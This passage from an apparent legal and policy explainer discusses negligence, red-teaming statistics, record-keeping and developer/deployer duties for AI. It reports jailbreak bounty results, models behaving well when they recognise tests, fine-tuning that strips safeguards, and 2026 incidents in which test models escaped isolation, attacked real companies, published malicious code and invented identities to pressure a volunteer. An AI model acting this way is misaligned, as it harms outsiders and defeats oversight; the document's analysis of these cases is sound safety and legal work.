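- In a private bounty scheme, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on nearly every forbidden question.
- The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version. In an automated test with 10,000 attacks, the new filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.
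- Anthropic then opened a version to the public for about a week in February 2025. Of the 339 participants, four got through all eight levels of the challenge, and one of them did so with a universal jailbreak.

The 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak were real evidence about the prototype, but little evidence about the looser version that followed. The automated test usefully compared results with and without filters, but only a person found the general weakness. A developer whose model could do grave harm would therefore struggle to justify using only one kind of tester. The hospital could reasonably do less, perhaps hiring a security tester and a clinician before launch and running automated tests after each update.

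### What a clean result proves

If a system fails at random with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, a tester sets that chance at 5% and solves for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
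|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A developer that reports 1,000 clean trials has not ruled out 3,000 failures in a million uses, though the true rate may be far lower, or zero. Whether 3,000 failures would be acceptable depends on the kind of failure, since a hospital might tolerate that many clumsy answers about parking but not that many leaked records.

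Some failures in real tests have been too rare for most exercises to detect. The three cases that Anthropic found in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts came from six test runs, or about one run in 23,500. A random check of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of the same ten questions may provide little more evidence than ten trials, and attackers don't choose requests at random. In the public competition, about one attack in 30 succeeded. If each attempt had that chance independently, 100 attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success. The attacker can then reuse a successful attack and share it, so a method that random testing would almost never find can work repeatedly.

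The bound is also weaker when a model recognises tests. Suppose a red team runs 1,000 trials, and the model recognises 90% of them as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 100 trials provide evidence about its behaviour outside tests, so the upper bound rises from 0.3% to 3%. If the model recognises every trial, a clean result gives no bound. Testers rarely know what share of trials the model recognised.

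This problem already affects how people interpret results. When Anthropic rebuilt one of its incidents as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the original, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to the real world. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

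Developers can use the Hand formula to decide when to stop, by comparing the cost of the next round of testing with the losses it is likely to prevent. This is a better basis than a count of clean trials. If another week costs $40,000 and testers spent the last week finding faults expected to cause $150,000 of harm, they should continue. If they found nothing in the last week, the developer should bring in different testers before concluding that little remains to be found, since the first group may have run out of ideas.

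If even one failure would be catastrophic, no feasible number of trials can show that the risk is low enough. The developer then needs safeguards that work when the model fails, such as limits on what the model can access. Without such safeguards, the developer has reason to withhold the dangerous ability.

### Is it negligent to leave it out?

A company that skips red-teaming is arguably negligent because red-teaming is a well-known precaution, a modest exercise costs little compared with a serious injury, and the company has chosen not to learn about its system's faults. If a tester hired after an accident can reproduce the fault in an afternoon, a court will reasonably wonder why nobody found it earlier.

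Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency* that courts assess fault by treating an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care, because the system's design reflects people's choices. A missing safeguard would then be evidence about the developer or deployer, even though the law can't hold the system itself responsible. The argument extends to testing, since people also decide whether to look for the faults that a safeguard should catch.

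An injured person would still have to prove that red-teaming would have made a difference. For a fault as rare as the X-ray tool's (one in 10,000), testers would need roughly 6,900 random trials to have a better than even chance of finding it. A skilled tester who knew where to look might need far fewer, so much of the case would depend on expert evidence about what a competent red team would have tried.

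A more basic objection is that red-teaming has no agreed definition, so the term could cover both an afternoon of casual prompting and a six-month investigation. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues compared company exercises and published research, and found wide differences in the exercises' purpose, the system tested, the testers' resources, and what the company did with the results. They thought companies that presented red-teaming as a cure for every risk were coming close to "security theater", a show of safety that protects nobody.

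Part of that criticism is now out of date. Testers have specialised benchmarks for many languages and types of harm, and public competitions have produced large collections of attacks. In 2026, developers and AISI also published unusually detailed accounts of tests that went wrong. But success rates from different exercises are still hard to compare, and there is no agreed standard for how many hours or trials are enough for a given risk.

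Because of this disagreement, whether a company did or didn't "red-team" is weak evidence of whether it took care. A court would learn more by comparing the harms the company listed with those it tested for, and by looking at which serious findings it left unfixed at release. A company that found a fault and ignored it may be in a worse legal position than one that never looked. There is a separate dispute about whether good testing should also give a company a legal defence.

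### Protection for outside researchers

Some of the most useful testers have no contract with the developer and may be breaking its terms of service, because rules against misuse often forbid requests that safety researchers need to make. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. They argued that company programmes that grant access to selected researchers do not solve this, because the company chooses who takes part.

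Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for this testing. The technical safe harbour is harder to run, because a developer's filters cannot easily distinguish a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants in advance, or that developers could offer an independent appeal after a suspension.

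A developer can waive only its own claims against a researcher, so its waiver doesn't bind prosecutors or third parties whose data the researcher sees. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer-crime law, but that policy concerns security flaws and may not cover tests for racial bias or dangerous medical advice. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office also declined to recommend exempting research on AI trustworthiness from the law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from other sources, such as the platforms' own rules.

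Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues compared AI with software security, where researchers have long had standard ways to report a flaw and give the company time to fix it. They recommended three changes:

- a standard report that describes the flaw, the system version and how to reproduce the result
- disclosure programmes at AI companies that accept more than conventional security bugs and protect the people who report
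- a shared system for passing reports to every company that the flaw may affect

The third recommendation matters because many AI products use the same few models, and an attack on one model often works on others. If a researcher tells only one hospital about a flaw in its chatbot, other hospitals that use the same model may remain exposed. But telling more people increases the risk that someone will leak the attack before everyone has fixed the flaw.

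Once a researcher has clearly reported a fault through a company's reporting channel, the company can no longer plausibly argue that the fault was unforeseeable. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to discourage reports. But discouraging reports doesn't remove the fault, and a company that made itself hard to warn would have trouble defending that choice in court.

### When a test harms outsiders

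In 2026, several organisations discovered that their security tests of AI models had reached real people and companies. The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model had to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The testers had turned off many of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

In Anthropic's cases, the models were told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the exercises, had left access open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped once it concluded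 that the target was real. When Anthropic reran that case from intermediate points, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have been luck that it stopped the first time.

Other developers had similar cases. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during tests that Irregular was running. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) describes a Meta model that got online through a misconfiguration at Irregular and exploited a flaw in an outside service.

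OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in an internal test got past their isolation themselves. They communicated through unauthorised channels, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for solutions to their test.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model invented identities to pressure a volunteer into approving malicious code for an open-source project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

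Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Six weeks later, after studying them more closely, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Both explanations can be true, because the models behaved badly and ordinary precautions would have kept that behaviour from reaching outsiders.

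| Missing precaution | What happened without it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that the test was sealed | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the internet was open | Anthropic asks partners to verify isolation before every evaluation |
| Stating clear limits | Anthropic's prompts did not say which systems were off limits | Prompts must list permitted targets and actions, as instructions |
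| Watching the test live | AISI noticed unusual traffic three days after the behaviour began | AISI is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test |
| Giving models a permitted way to finish | At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks the models discussed with one another were ones that no model had ever solved | OpenAI is training models to report broken tasks and stop; AISI and Anthropic want testers to confirm that tasks are solvable |
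| Passing on early warnings | An OpenAI team saw disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders handling a related July incident did not grasp its significance | For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |

OpenAI already had monitors for its models' reasoning but had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed only a sample of most test transcripts, and only after the tests. Both companies had protected their customers better than they had protected outsiders whom their tests could harm.

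A developer's duty of care extends to those strangers if the risk to them was foreseeable. Before 2026, a tester might have argued that no model had ever done such a thing. That argument became much weaker for everyone after OpenAI disclosed its case on July 21, 2026. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The burden of checking an internet connection is also tiny compared with the harm from a break-in. An affected company might still struggle to recover purely financial losses.

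Disclosure helped others find their own incidents. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It notified the affected organisations on July 27, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything. Google contacted the companies its model had entered. It judged that the break-ins did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). METR (2026), which also tests frontier models, reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of models hacking outsiders.

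The new precautions make some tests less realistic. A sealed environment gives weaker evidence of what a model could do on the open internet, and the model may more easily recognise it as a test. AISI therefore still allows internet access where testers can justify it, and is building controls that limit what a model can reach. Before such a test begins, Anthropic and its partners decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its permitted limits.

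## What records should be kept, and can they be used against the company that keeps them?

A company that builds or uses an AI system should keep enough records for an outsider to work out what the system did, what the company knew about its faults, who decided how to respond, and when. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery, so an injured person who sues can usually obtain these records and use them against the company. For example, test results that show a developer was careful may also show that it knew of the danger.

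### Different records for different readers

The public mostly sees system cards or model cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities, tests and known risks. The law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists these cards, risk assessments and incident reports among the common requirements of recent laws in California, New York and the EU. Cards help buyers compare models but are usually too general to explain a particular injury.

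Regulators need a technical file. According to Kierans and colleagues, under EU law the file for the most capable general-purpose models should cover the developer's evaluation methods, its adversarial testing and how the system's components fit together. The file can include trade secrets and security details because regulators see it on request and the public does not.

A deployer needs instructions and a frank list of the system's known limits. For example, a hospital using an AI tool to detect pneumonia needs to know which scanners and patient groups the developer's tests covered, how many cases the tool missed in each, and what changed in the latest update. A general statement that the developer tested the tool on diverse data is of little use to the hospital.

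Investigators need logs, full test results, incident files and records of decisions. Logs are especially important for AI agents, which may take dozens of steps that nobody watches. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) treats the log of these steps as the main evidence for deciding who is responsible. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). A log would show whether he had approved spending money and at which step the agent went beyond his instructions.

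### The records of one missed pneumonia

Suppose the developer of the X-ray tool releases version 4 in March. On May 6 the tool marks a patient's X-ray as clear, a radiologist agrees, and the patient's pneumonia goes untreated until she needs intensive care. Her lawyer obtains these records:

| Question | Record | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The hospital's log | Version 4 read an image from a portable scanner, and the radiologist accepted the answer after eight seconds |
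| What did the developer know before release? | Its test results | Version 4 missed 9% of pneumonia cases on portable scanners and 4% on fixed ones |
| Who decided to release it? | The decision record | The head of product approved it on March 1, on condition that customers received a warning |
| What did the hospital know? | The release notes and delivery record | The warning was on page 31, and the notes went to the IT department but not to radiology |
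| When did the developer learn of harm? | The incident file | On April 10 another hospital reported three missed cases, all on portable scanners |
| What did the developer do? | The incident file and change log | It alerted its other customers on May 15 and corrected the tool in June |

The developer's best evidence is that it tested portable scanners separately and wrote a warning. The most damaging evidence against it is that it knew about three missed cases for 26 days before this patient's X-ray and told none of its other customers. A developer that had tested only the overall miss rate and thrown away complaints would have no such evidence, helpful or damaging.

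The value of these records as evidence depends largely on their dates, so the company should store them where nobody can secretly alter them. It should also record the reasons for a decision when it makes the decision. If the head of product wrote on March 1 that version 4 caught far more cases overall, and that delay would harm other patients, a jury may believe it. The same explanation is less convincing if it first appears after the lawsuit is filed.

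### How long to keep them

Legal retention periods differ widely, partly because they cover different records. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes a rule for frontier developers' audit reports. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describes a broader rule for automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Once the EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems apply, they will set separate periods for each system's technical file and its logs. These systems include many medical and hiring tools.

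| Law | Who must keep what | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Frontier developers: the unredacted audit report | As long as the model is deployed, plus five years |
| Colorado | Developers and deployers: compliance records | Three years |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems: the technical file | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems: automatic logs under their control | Six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it |

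Keeping logs for six months is too short for many injuries. If the X-ray tool missed a small tumour, the patient might not find out for two years. In many American states, the time limit for suing starts only when the patient discovers the injury or should have discovered it. A hospital that had deleted its logs by then could not show which version of the tool analysed the image or whether a radiologist checked it. The developer might still have a complete technical file for the tool, but it would contain nothing about this patient.

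Colorado's law also affects what a deployer has to record. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must explain the tool's role and give the person a simple way to request more information, including the system's name and version number. The deployer therefore needs to have logged which version it used for that decision.

A company can keep full logs for a limited time and preserve those connected with a complaint or incident for much longer. This poses less risk to privacy than keeping everything for ten years. Once the company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has to suspend routine deletion of anything relevant. In 2025, a federal magistrate judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. Its duty to keep new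 logs under the order ended that September.

### How complete are the published records?

Outsiders can't see most of these files, but they can measure what developers publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then clarify or correct their entries, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

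The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

Companies published much more about what their models could do than about what could go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies reported testing their models' abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. On average, companies earned 69% of the points for their acceptable-use policies, 43% for monitoring after release and 32% for risks.

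The 17-point drop from the 2024 average of 58 is not a reliable measure of the change in transparency, because the indicators also changed. According to Stanford CRFM's own summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several indicators stricter and added new ones, leaving only nine of the 100 unchanged. Better evidence of a decline is that 30% of the companies they approached agreed to submit reports, compared with 74% a year earlier.

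The index covers models from before the recent American state laws took effect, and it leaves out thousands of smaller developers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the platform Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, but the cards varied widely in quality. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) assessed machine-readable inventories of what goes into Hugging Face models. The largest gaps were in the fields drawn from model cards, and according to the study, counting filled-in fields can overstate quality.

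A company that publishes little about its AI tool may still keep excellent internal records. A court can order the company to produce them, but unpublished records don't help a hospital decide whether to buy the tool.

### Why a company may prefer not to know

Wan and colleagues suggest one reason companies publish more about their AI systems' abilities than about their risks. Good results on ability tests attract customers, while reports of risks could increase a company's liability. Ramakrishnan argues more generally that a company that investigates a danger can cite its diligence as proof of care, but also creates evidence that its product can cause the injury and that it knew of the risk. That evidence may expose it to punitive damages on top of compensation. A purely self-interested company may therefore do better by not investigating.

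Suppose a developer suspects a serious fault but has not investigated it. There is a 10% chance that the fault exists, and if it does, it will cause $50 million of harm unless the developer fixes it. Investigating would cost $1 million, and fixing the fault would cost another $20 million. If the developer doesn't investigate, the victims have only a 30% chance of proving their case.

- Expected harm if nobody looks: 10% × $50 million = $5 million
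- Expected cost of investigating and fixing any fault: $1 million + 10% × $20 million = $3 million
- Expected payments if the developer doesn't look: 10% × 30% × $50 million = $1.5 million

Investigating is worth it for society but not for the developer. Failing to investigate is negligent under the Hand formula, since $3 million of precautions would avert $5 million of harm. But the victims would struggle to prove these figures, because the developer never collected them.

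The same incentive can affect how a developer releases a model. Ramakrishnan compares a model that stays on its developer's servers, where logs record how people use it, with one whose weights anyone can download. After a cyberattack, victims would find it much harder to prove that the attacker had used the downloaded model. Publishing the weights leaves less evidence against the developer, even though it may be riskier for the public. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a court may find the decision to publish careless in itself.

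This problem arises with every kind of dangerous product, but Ramakrishnan finds it especially troubling for frontier AI. Regulators and university scientists can test a chemical themselves, but much of the expertise and information needed to study the most advanced models is inside the companies that build them. Some of the gravest risks are also still poorly understood.

Early lawsuits show that both sides can use the same testing as evidence. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. In its answer, OpenAI cites "thorough testing" before release and a published scorecard showing that the model passed. Internal schedules, test results and messages would help a jury decide between these accounts.

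### When records are missing

American law punishes the deletion of records only in some circumstances, which makes it more attractive for companies not to keep them. Under the federal rules of civil procedure, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them. But the judge must first find that the party had a duty to preserve them for litigation, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. Routine deletion before anyone expected a lawsuit doesn't meet that test, and neither does never creating a log.

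Some state courts have gone further in medical cases. In *Public Health Trust v. Valcin* (1987), a patient could not prove her case partly because the hospital had no adequate record of her operation. Florida's Supreme Court held that when the lack of such records hinders a patient's case, the hospital may have to prove that it was not negligent. A similar rule for AI would give a hospital a strong reason to log what the X-ray tool does. In the example above, though, the rule would have to double the victims' chance of winning, from 30% to 60%, before investigating would cost the hospital as little as not investigating.

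The European Commission proposed a similar rule for AI in 2022. As Kierans and colleagues describe it, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing harm. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, contains a comparable presumption that a product was defective. That presumption works well against a company that hides its records, but it is less clear what a court should do when a company truthfully says it has none.

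### Later repairs and privileged reports

A company might also hesitate to fix a fault because the repair could look like an admission of liability. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence addresses this by barring the use of later safety measures to prove negligence or a defect. The patient injured on May 6 could not use the June correction to prove that version 4 was unreasonably dangerous, but she could use it to rebut a claim by the developer that no correction had been feasible. A patient injured in July at a hospital still running version 4 could also use the correction, because it came before that injury.

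The rule encourages repair more than investigation. Many federal courts treat the analysis that led to a repair as separate from the repair, so a jury may still see an internal report explaining why the tool failed on portable scanners. The rule also doesn't keep out the April incident file, because the developer created it before this patient's injury.

Legal privilege offers more secrecy. If engineers describe a fault in confidence to the company's lawyers to get legal advice, the other side usually can't obtain those messages. The underlying facts aren't protected, so an engineer may still have to testify about what the tests showed. Sending a routine report through a lawyer doesn't make it privileged either. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One's lawyers commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant. A federal court ordered the bank to hand it over because the bank would have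 wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway and had shared it with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant.

Companies can respond to such rulings by writing less down and telling fewer people. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on interviews with people who handle data breaches, found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from putting recommendations in writing, restricted who saw the findings, and sometimes told them not to produce a final report. This left engineers with less information to help them prevent the next breach.

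The same habits would be harmful in AI, where several organisations found their own 2026 security incidents only after OpenAI had published an account of its case. In 2005 Congress tried a narrower approach for American hospitals. Analyses of medical errors that hospitals prepare for registered patient safety organisations are generally privileged, but courts can still obtain the patients' original records. A similar rule for AI could let developers share their analyses of failures while leaving logs and test results open to injured people. Those people would still lose access to the analysis, which is often the clearest explanation of what went wrong.

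### Compulsory records

If the law requires every developer to assess risks and report incidents, a company can no longer avoid creating evidence by choosing not to look for problems. Ramakrishnan notes that chemical and car makers already have such duties, and attributes part of the problem in AI to the lack of them. The laws Cooley describes begin to impose these duties, mainly on the largest developers.

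A legal duty to write a risk assessment doesn't guarantee a serious investigation, because a developer can choose easy tests and report the results accurately. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance had coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Kierans and colleagues recommend that companies also record how they weighed safety against other goals, and why.

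Ramakrishnan suggests making developers that lose a lawsuit pay extra damages if they had not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent independent investigators. If courts tripled the damages in the example above, a developer that didn't investigate would expect to pay $4.5 million, compared with $3 million for investigating and fixing the fault. Higher damages give a developer no reason to investigate, though, if victims can't prove that its system injured them or if it is already insolvent. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change to liability would be enough, and concludes that regulators or independent experts need the power to check a developer's investigations before harm occurs.

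### Does good documentation pay?

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's liability. Courts judge care partly by published standards, and the developer can use its records to show that it followed them. They cite a study by Decker and Rauhut in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records could reduce a nuclear operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. But the study covers what experienced people expect in an industry with strict regulation and a legal cap on damages, so it doesn't show how often records will help an AI developer in front of a jury.

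The transparency index provides some indirect support. IBM and xAI are both American and face broadly the same liability law, yet IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, more than double the average of the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risk. Fear of lawsuits may discourage disclosure, but it doesn't stop companies from disclosing when customers insist.

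Whether a file helps or hurts a company depends largely on what the company did next. If the X-ray tool's developer had warned every customer on April 11, the incident file would show that it acted within a day of the first report. A developer can improve its position by closing each serious finding with a dated decision, the name of the person who made it and the reasons, even when the decision is to accept the risk. Leaving out this record on a lawyer's advice may spare the company one embarrassing document, but the file will still contain the other hospital's warning and no reply to it.

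## Which duties fall to the developer and which to the deployer?

In general, a developer should test its model, correct faults in it and warn its customers. A deployer should check that the system works in its own setting, supervise its use and find out what happens to the people it affects. This is because a precaution belongs with whoever can take it most cheaply and effectively. Lawyers call that party the "cheapest cost avoider", an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

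In the Hand formula, the burden of a precaution depends on who takes it. Suppose 500 hospitals use the pneumonia tool, and a new version needs testing on portable scanners. The developer can do this once for $100,000. If each hospital did it for $5,000, the total would be $2.5 million. But a hospital can check its own logs in an afternoon to see whether its radiologists have stopped reading X-rays carefully, while the developer would need access to the records of all 500 hospitals.

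Even an easy precaution has to work. A hospital could easily tell its radiologists to be careful, but that would do little about an error they cannot detect.

The developer and the deployer each owe a duty of care, and a court can find both negligent and divide the loss between them, as Judge Hand did in the case of the sunken barge. What each can reasonably do depends on what it knows and controls.

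| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Can inspect, retrain and compare every version | Usually sees only what goes in and what comes out |
| Sight of real use | Many customers, but with little context, and only if it hosts the system or receives data from it | Its own users, in context |
| Knowledge of outcomes | Mostly what customers report | Can often follow up its own cases |
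| Expertise | How the system works and how it tends to fail | The job the system is doing, such as medicine or hiring |
| Power to change or withdraw | Can correct the model, and can withdraw it if it hosts it | Can change settings, overrule an answer or stop using the system |

Even the deployer can't observe every outcome. A hospital may learn within days that a patient had pneumonia after all, but an employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. The employer can still compare how often different groups pass, or interview a few randomly chosen applicants with low scores.

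### How the form of release changes the answer

A developer that hosts its model can monitor it, correct it and cut off users after release, but it still sees only part of how the model is used. When a hospital's chatbot passes a patient's question to the model, the developer may see the question without knowing what is in the patient's records or what the patient did next. Some business contracts stop the developer from keeping conversations. If a cloud company runs the model for customers, the developer may never receive the logs.

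A developer that publishes the weights gives up these powers. It can release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it. The deployer can keep the same version for as long as it likes, so no update will change the system without its knowledge, and it can run as many tests as it wants without sending patient data to anyone. The deployer also takes over work that a hosting developer would do, including filtering requests, watching for misuse and installing security fixes.

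Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, often adds a third company between the developer and the deployer. A clinic might buy a medical chatbot from a small software firm that fine-tuned a large developer's model. The developer can't test a version it has never seen, but the software firm can run the same safety tests before and after fine-tuning.

Those tests matter because fine-tuning can undo a developer's safeguards. Qi and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though by less. The researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so the problem also affects models whose weights are not published. On a hosted service, however, the developer can screen the training data and test the fine-tuned model before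 anyone uses it.

Some laws already treat a company that changes a system as its developer. Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company becomes a developer if it deliberately modifies an automated tool so that it now influences important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. The original maker stops counting as a developer if an unaffiliated company's changes alter the tool's intended use. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider.

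Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that a publisher of open weights should not be liable under American employment law when an employer downloads the model and uses it to discriminate. In Chang's view, the employer remains responsible because it has not handed any decision to the publisher. No court has ruled on this argument, and it doesn't settle whether publishing the model was negligent. Besides testing the model before publication, a publisher can describe the model's limits and supply tests for users to run.

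### A hiring tool that starts rejecting older applicants

Suppose 300 employers use a hosted hiring tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100. One of them, a parcel company, has set the tool to reject anyone who scores below 50. On June 1 the developer releases an update that gives more weight to recent training courses, which older applicants tend to list less often. At the parcel company, the pass rate for applicants over 40 falls from 30% to 24%, while the rate for younger applicants stays at 30%. Nobody notices until a rejected driver complains in November.

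The best time to catch this fault was before the release, when the developer could have scored the same past applications with both versions. The developer needed to compare the scores of real older and younger applicants, estimating their ages from graduation years if it had no dates of birth. A quick test that changed only the dates on an application, to make the same person appear 25 years older, would have missed the fault because the tool was reacting to courses rather than dates.

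After the release, the developer was also much better placed to detect the change. The formula used earlier for the X-ray tool shows how many older applicants a company would need from before the update, and how many from after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) ÷ (0.30 − 0.24)² ≈ 855

If the parcel company gets 100 older applicants a month, it would need more than eight months of applications after the update to detect the fall. Even a careful employer might well have found nothing by November. If the other employers are of similar size and the fall was the same at each, the developer would have had enough applications in about a day.

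The parcel company had other ways to notice the problem. For example, a recruiter who read 20 rejected applications a week might have wondered why drivers with decades of experience were being rejected for lacking a course unrelated to driving a van.

| Missed precaution | Who should have taken it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the two versions before release | Developer | It has both versions, and one test protects 300 employers |
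| Announcing that the update changes scores | Developer | Employers can't see the change themselves |
| Tracking pass rates by age across customers | Developer | It has enough applications to detect the fall quickly |
| Reading a sample of rejected applications | Employer | It knows what the job requires |
| Suspending automatic rejection until it has checked an announced update | Employer | It controls the setting |
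| Recording the score and version for each application | Both | The developer has to supply the version number, and the employer has to keep it |
| Restoring the earlier version | Developer | It runs the model |
| Reconsidering the people rejected since June | Employer | Only it can offer them the job |

On these facts, the developer bears most of the fault. The balance would shift if the developer had warned customers on June 1 and the parcel company had ignored the warning, or if the instructions had said never to use the score for automatic rejection. It would also shift if each employer ran the tool on its own computers. The developer could then track pass rates only if employers sent it the numbers, so the contract would have to require this.

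### The division in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides the work similarly for high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools, although the EU has postponed these rules. Article 72 requires the provider (the Act's term for the developer that places a system on the market) to set up and document a monitoring system proportionate to the risk. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act.

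The deployer's duties relate more to daily use. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 26* says deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it operates, and report risks and incidents to the provider and the authorities. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives when it uses such a system in the workplace. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, a deployer is responsible for the quality of the input data only to the extent that it controls the data. This follows the cheapest-precaution principle closely, since a hospital can replace a faulty scanner but can't change the images the developer used to train the model.

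Each side's monitoring depends on the other's, which is a weakness. A deployer monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use", so if the hiring tool's instructions don't mention comparing pass rates by age, the parcel company could follow them exactly and still miss the fault. The provider relies partly on data that deployers may send, and a busy employer may send none. A contract can address this by specifying which figures the deployer will report, how often, and how quickly the provider must respond.

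### Can a contract shift the liability?

A contract can also move the cost of an accident from one company to the other. In an indemnity clause, one side promises to pay for the other's legal liability. If the parcel company had agreed to indemnify the developer, it might have had to pay for the developer's failure to test the update.

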